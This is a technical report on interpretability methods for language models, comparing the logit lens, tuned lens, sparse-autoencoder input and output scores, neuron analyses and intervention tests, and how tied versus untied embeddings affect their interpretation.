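A model has to use the token matrices' coordinates only at its two ends, where the first layer receives rows of W_E and W_U turns the final vector into logits. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that each layer in between may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. A "Paris" feature halfway through an untied model may therefore match neither matrix.

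Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured this drift in Pythia-12B. The further apart two layers were, the less their stream vectors varied along the same directions. Pythia is untied, so the drift doesn't depend on tying. Tying doesn't prevent it either. On a sample text, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. At most layers, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's own average prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the average predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

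The tuned lens corrects for changing coordinates, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction, so given a direction that records "Paris", it may return the words that usually follow "Paris". Barez and colleagues note that both lenses are correlational, so a token that a lens can recover from a vector may have no effect on what the model does next.

A coherent token list is also weaker evidence than it looks. Belrose and colleagues scored token lists from a small Pythia model by how similar the tokens were in meaning. For one set of attention weights, the logit lens scored 0.116, the same as the tuned lens scored after they shuffled the weights at random. The tuned lens scored 0.167 on the real weights, but only the comparison with shuffled weights shows how much of that score is meaningful.

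### When the logit lens returns the input token

Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the token the model had just read. The sizes of both models confirm that they are tied. BLOOM-560M has about 302 million parameters in its layers and 257 million in one token matrix, for a total of 559 million. OPT-125M has about 85 million in its layers and 39 million in one token matrix, and a second matrix would bring the total to more than 160 million.

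If the input token's embedding row survives in the residual stream, a tied model's tendency to predict the input token again would produce this echo, but the same leftover row shouldn't cause one in an untied model.

Tying doesn't always produce the echo, since the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which is also tied. Perhaps GPT-2's early layers cancel or outweigh the input row sooner. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's later layers can work without that row, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it. Nobody appears to have compared the echo in matched tied and untied models.

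If the lens ranks the current token suspiciously high, a researcher can subtract that token's input row from the residual stream, scaled as the model scales it, and run the lens again. If the token's rank drops, its high rank came from the input row still present in the stream and is weak evidence about the model's prediction.

### Features with a reading and a writing direction

So far, this report has treated a feature as a single direction, but researchers often work with units that have one direction for detecting something and another for writing to the residual stream.

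A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately to rebuild a model's stream vectors from a few active features at a time. For a stream vector x, it computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

where σ sets most activations to zero. Row i of W_enc is feature i's reading direction, and column i of W_dec is its writing direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the writing direction as the better representation of the feature, because a detector's weights may also reflect signals it needs to filter out. The autoencoder isn't part of the language model, so "writing" here means contributing to the rebuilt vector.

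An MLP neuron, in contrast, really does write to the stream. In GPT-2, a neuron with weights w_in and w_out adds

σ(w_in · x + b) × w_out

where σ is now the MLP's activation function. A researcher can compare each of the two directions with each token matrix, which makes four lists in an untied model and two in a tied one.

### The input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used two scores to distinguish input features from output features. They sampled 100 autoencoder features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200. Both models have tied embeddings, like the rest of the Gemma 2 family.

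Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's writing direction. For the input score, Arad and colleagues collected 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and noted the token in each on which it was most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are among those 20.

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. They then found whichever of the 20 tokens now ranked highest in the model's prediction. With rank r, probability p and a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculated

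P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature raised − P without

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is above 0.99 for any token ranked in the top 2,500. In effect, the output score is the probability the intervention gives to the highest-ranked token on the list.

Features in the first half of the model tended to score high on input and near zero on output, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both, as these three from Gemma 2 2B illustrate.

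| Feature | Top logit-lens tokens | Input score | Output score | Text when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, no. 9508 | Forms of "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | Repeats "school" |
| Layer 22, no. 8827 | Forms of "hair" | 0 | 0.81 | Mentions hair in a fluent sentence; repeats "hair" if steered harder |
| Layer 18, no. 6820 | Forms of "contact", with "lenses" lower down | 0.87 | 0.22 | Repeats "lenses" |

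The "primary" feature has a low output score because it affects the output without promoting the tokens on its list. Raising it strongly makes the model continue as if the preceding word were "primary", so it writes "school". The "contact" feature behaves similarly, but its likely continuation happens to be on its list too, which gives it a moderate output score.

Arad and colleagues found the same tendency more widely. When they steered with features that had high input scores, the model often produced words that commonly occur next to the feature's top logit-lens token. For these features, the top logit-lens tokens are a better guide to the model's input than to its output.

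### Does the output score pick better features for steering?

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its text towards a concept. Arad and colleagues steered each feature on 50 prompts and counted how often any of the feature's 20 tokens appeared in up to 20 tokens of new text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size averaged about the same as all features. Within the later layers alone, selecting features by output score still raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the score does more than identify late features.

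This test is partly circular, because the output score and the count both increase when a feature produces the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a more independent test. A language model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, being fluent and following the instruction, and the benchmark takes their harmonic mean. The results below are for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

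| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, Wu and colleagues' result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features improved the score two- to threefold over Wu and colleagues' result, but the improvement over their own rerun was a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The selected average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the test, so the comparison with LoRA and prompting favors the selected features. The output score is still useful for choosing which features to steer, especially because it needs only one run of the model per feature.

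Jørgensen and Hansen later used the output score as one of several filters and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. They also used labelled data to choose and name features, so their result doesn't show how much the output score contributed. They too worked with Gemma 2, so neither paper tests the score on an untied model.

### Would the input score work in an untied model?

Arad and colleagues found high input scores as early as layers 0 and 1, and took this as evidence that the logit lens can be informative there. In a tied model, though, a feature that copies a token's input row will match the same token's output row. The lens can then recover the input even if the layer hasn't computed any prediction, so a high score on their measure probably doesn't show that an early layer has computed one.

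In an untied model, an early "primary" feature could lie close to the input row for "primary" and nearly perpendicular to its output row. The feature would still detect the word, but its input score would be low. If the direct path had learned that "school" often follows "primary", "school" might top the feature's token list. Steering would also promote "school", which could give the feature a high output score. A feature that detects "primary" could therefore count as an input feature in a tied model and an output feature in an untied one.

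Several neurons in OLMo-7B, which is untied, suggest that this happens. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines some early neurons with both token matrices. One neuron in layer 4 activates on "Egypt". Its weights match "Egypt" when compared with W_E, but when they are compared with W_U, the neuron appears to predict "ian", as in "Egyptian". Other neurons in that layer respond to Denmark, Thailand or Italy, and their weights matched country names when Gerstner and Schütze switched to W_E. They describe these as quick analyses of neurons that caught their attention, so the results don't show how common the pattern is.

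For an untied model, the input score's list could come from W_E and the output score's list from W_U, but this may work only in the first few layers. Chang and Bergen found that even the first layer of Pythia-160M turned the stream vectors sharply towards the final ones, so W_E could stop matching them quite early. Running both versions of the score on an untied model such as Llama 3.1 8B would show how much of the early-layer result depends on tying. The late-layer result should carry over to untied models more easily, since late features have to affect the output through W_U whether or not the embeddings are tied.

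### Prediction and suppression neurons

Evidence from neurons supports that last expectation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, multiplied each neuron's writing direction by the unembedding and studied how the resulting scores were distributed over the vocabulary. They describe three patterns:

- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small, related set of tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. One example raises numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
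- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set, for instance tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- A partition neuron splits much of the vocabulary in two, raising tokens that begin with a space, for example, and lowering those that don't.

Kurtosis and skew identify the first two kinds. High kurtosis means that a few tokens have unusually extreme scores, and skew shows whether those scores are mostly positive or negative.

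In five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random seeds, prediction neurons became more common in the second half of the layers, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them near the end. GPT-2 is tied, so a neuron that only represents the current token could look as if it predicts that token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five untied Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern. This is good evidence that the late neurons' output role doesn't depend on tying.

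Activating examples alone can also mislead about suppression neurons, which are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A researcher who looked only at the texts could easily label a neuron "predicts years" when it makes years less likely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and so keep the model from becoming overconfident.

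### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' reading and writing directions with each other, without using either token matrix. They studied 12 models with gated MLPs, where each neuron has two reading directions and adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

to the stream. Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. If w_in and w_out have a cosine similarity above 0.5, the neuron tends to strengthen a direction it detects, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. Below −0.5, it tends to weaken that direction, which they call depletion. Some cases depend on w_gate as well.

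Six of the models are tied and six are untied.

| Tied | Untied |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 2 7B |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| OLMo-1B (original version) | OLMo-7B |
| | Mistral 7B |
| | Yi 6B |

In all 12 models, the median similarity between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative at the end, so this shift from enrichment to depletion doesn't require tying. GPT-2 shows depletion mostly in its earlier layers, but its neurons are ungated. Tying can't explain the difference, because the tied models in the table follow the general pattern.

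A match between a neuron's reading and writing directions doesn't show whether the shared concept is an input or an output. In OLMo-7B, one enrichment neuron in layer 28 of 32 reads and writes a direction that matches "review" in W_U. It is most active at the end of an e-book's description, just before the heading "Reviews". The neuron reads an emerging prediction, and the word need not have appeared in the text. In a tied model, the same match with "review" could have indicated either an input or an output.

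### Tests that do not need a token list

An input test changes the text and measures the feature, while an output test changes the feature and measures the model's prediction. Both tests work the same way whether or not the embeddings are tied.

For the input test, it helps to separate the current token from the next one. The activating texts should include some where "Paris" has just appeared and something else follows, and others where "Paris" comes next but hasn't appeared yet. Gurnee and colleagues used a measure that suits this comparison. If a label such as "the current token is Paris" applies at a fraction β of positions, the share of the activation's variance that it explains is

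1 − ((1 − β)σ₀² + βσ₁²) / σ²

where σ² is the overall variance, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances at positions without and with the label. They moved labels by one position to find neurons that respond to the previous token. Moving them the other way tests for the next token.

Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in otherwise identical sentences makes the test causal. Even then, it shows only what turns the feature on.

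For the output test, researchers can add the direction to a neutral text or remove it where it is normally active, and compare next-token probabilities. Setting it to zero can mislead, because later layers may rely on a constant amount of it. Belrose and colleagues instead replaced it with its average. For a direction v of length 1, a stream vector x and the average stream vector x̄, the edited vector is

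x′ = x + ((x̄ − x) · v) v

If removing the feature lowers the probability of "Paris", the feature was helping to predict it. If nothing changes, the feature may still matter, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Another test is to copy the component along v from one text's stream into another's and see whether the prediction changes to match. In each case, random directions of the same length provide a baseline. It is better to test several strengths than one, since almost any direction will disrupt the text if it is strong enough.

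An experiment by Belrose and colleagues shows why names from token lists need such tests. They looked for MLP weight vectors whose logit-lens tokens were toxic and switched off the 20 worst. In OPT-125M, toxic completions fell from 50% to 43%. The method did not significantly reduce toxic completions in four other small models: GPT-2 Medium, GPT-Neo-125M and two Pythia models. These four include both tied and untied models.

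### Direct and total effects

The logit lens estimates a feature's direct effect, which is how much its direction v changes the logits if the later layers' outputs stay fixed. The total effect also includes how those layers respond to v. A researcher can measure the total effect by adding v at the feature's layer and running the rest of the model.

For example, suppose a tied model has the rows Paris = (1, 0, 0), hotel = (0, 1, 0) and the = (0, 0, 1), ignoring normalisation, and suppose v is (1, 0, 0). In one case, later layers use v as a sign that "Paris" has just appeared, so they cancel it and add twice the row for "hotel". In the other, they leave v unchanged.

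| Token | Direct effect | Total effect if later layers respond to v | Total effect if they leave v alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| hotel | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit lens gives the same list in both cases, but the feature is an output feature for "Paris" only in the second. The "primary" feature in Gemma 2 resembles the first case, since its direct effect favours "primary" but its total effect favours "school".

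The two effects can differ even in the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium's final layer whose direct effect on the logits varied less between tokens than that of any other neuron in the model. Its output weight vector was long, so activating it increased the divisor in the final normalisation. This shrank all the differences between logits and made the prediction less certain. No list of tokens could describe this role, even though the neuron's effect on the output is clear.

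Measuring total effects one text at a time is slow. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates an average. For each layer ℓ, it calculates how a small change in the stream alters the final vectors at the same position and later ones, then averages the resulting matrices of derivatives over positions and 1,000 texts. With this average matrix J_ℓ, the estimated effect of v on token j is

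u_j · (J_ℓ v)

The ordinary logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves v unchanged. In the example above, J_ℓ v would be (0, 2, 0) in the first case, so "hotel" would come first. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads directions this way, listing the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

This lens is most useful in the middle layers, where features may match neither token matrix. The concepts it finds there are often neither the current word nor the next one. For instance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the first third of the model, its lists were mostly noise.

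The method still can't separate input features from output features on its own. Because the average includes later positions, a feature that records "Paris" could score highly for "Paris" just because texts tend to repeat names. The Anthropic researchers also tried restricting the average to the same position, which measures the effect on the next token alone. The method also assumes small changes and averages over contexts, so a direct intervention is the better check on any particular text.

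### Separating the roles of a shared matrix

Tying constrains training, but an analyst can undo it afterward by copying the shared matrix into two identical ones. This leaves every prediction unchanged and lets the analyst edit one copy without changing the other. The model's configuration must record the embeddings as untied, or the software may join the copies again when it reloads the model.

Editing the input copy tests whether the feature depends on a token's input vector. If we replace the input row for "Paris" with the average row, the model can no longer identify "Paris" in its input, but the output row for "Paris" is unchanged. A feature that responds to "Paris" in the input should then stop activating.

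In the output copy, we can remove each row's component along v, where v has length 1:

u_j′ = u_j − (u_j · v) v

The rows should already include the gains of the final normalisation. Since u_j′ · v is now zero for every token, v cannot directly change any logit, except through its effect on the normalisation's divisor. If adding v at its own layer still raises the logit for "Paris", later layers must be turning it into another direction that promotes the word. This edit also removes anything else the model expresses along v, so the fair comparison is between the edited model with and without the feature added.

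The copies still hold values trained for both roles, so editing them doesn't show what an untied model would have learned. An untied model allows the same edits without copying.

### One feature in both kinds of model

The table shows what we should expect from a pure input feature and a pure output feature for "Paris", in a tied model and in an untied one. These are predictions from the arguments above, since no published study seems to have run all of these tests on a matched pair of models.

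| Test | Feature that records "Paris" | Feature that promotes "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Token list in the tied model | "Paris" may come first | "Paris" may come first |
| W_E list in the untied model | "Paris" may come first | Usually no match |
| W_U list in the untied model | No match, or words that follow "Paris" | "Paris" may come first |
| Activation after "She flew to Paris" | High | Low |
| Activation after "The capital of France is" | Low | High |
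| Adding the feature to a neutral prompt | Raises words that follow "Paris" | Raises "Paris" |
| Setting it to its average after "The capital of France is" | Little change | Lowers "Paris", unless other features compensate |

Only the token lists differ between the two models. In the early layers of the untied model, they may suggest an answer that the other tests can confirm. In the middle layers, they may give no match, so the researcher has to rely on the same interventions as in the tied model.

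Real features will often give mixed results. A feature that is active throughout an article about Paris might respond to "Eiffel" and "Seine" as well as "Paris", and slightly promote all three. "Paris" alone is a poor label for such a feature. Recording what activates it separately from what it promotes is more informative, as with the OLMo-7B neuron that responds to "Egypt" and seems to predict "ian".
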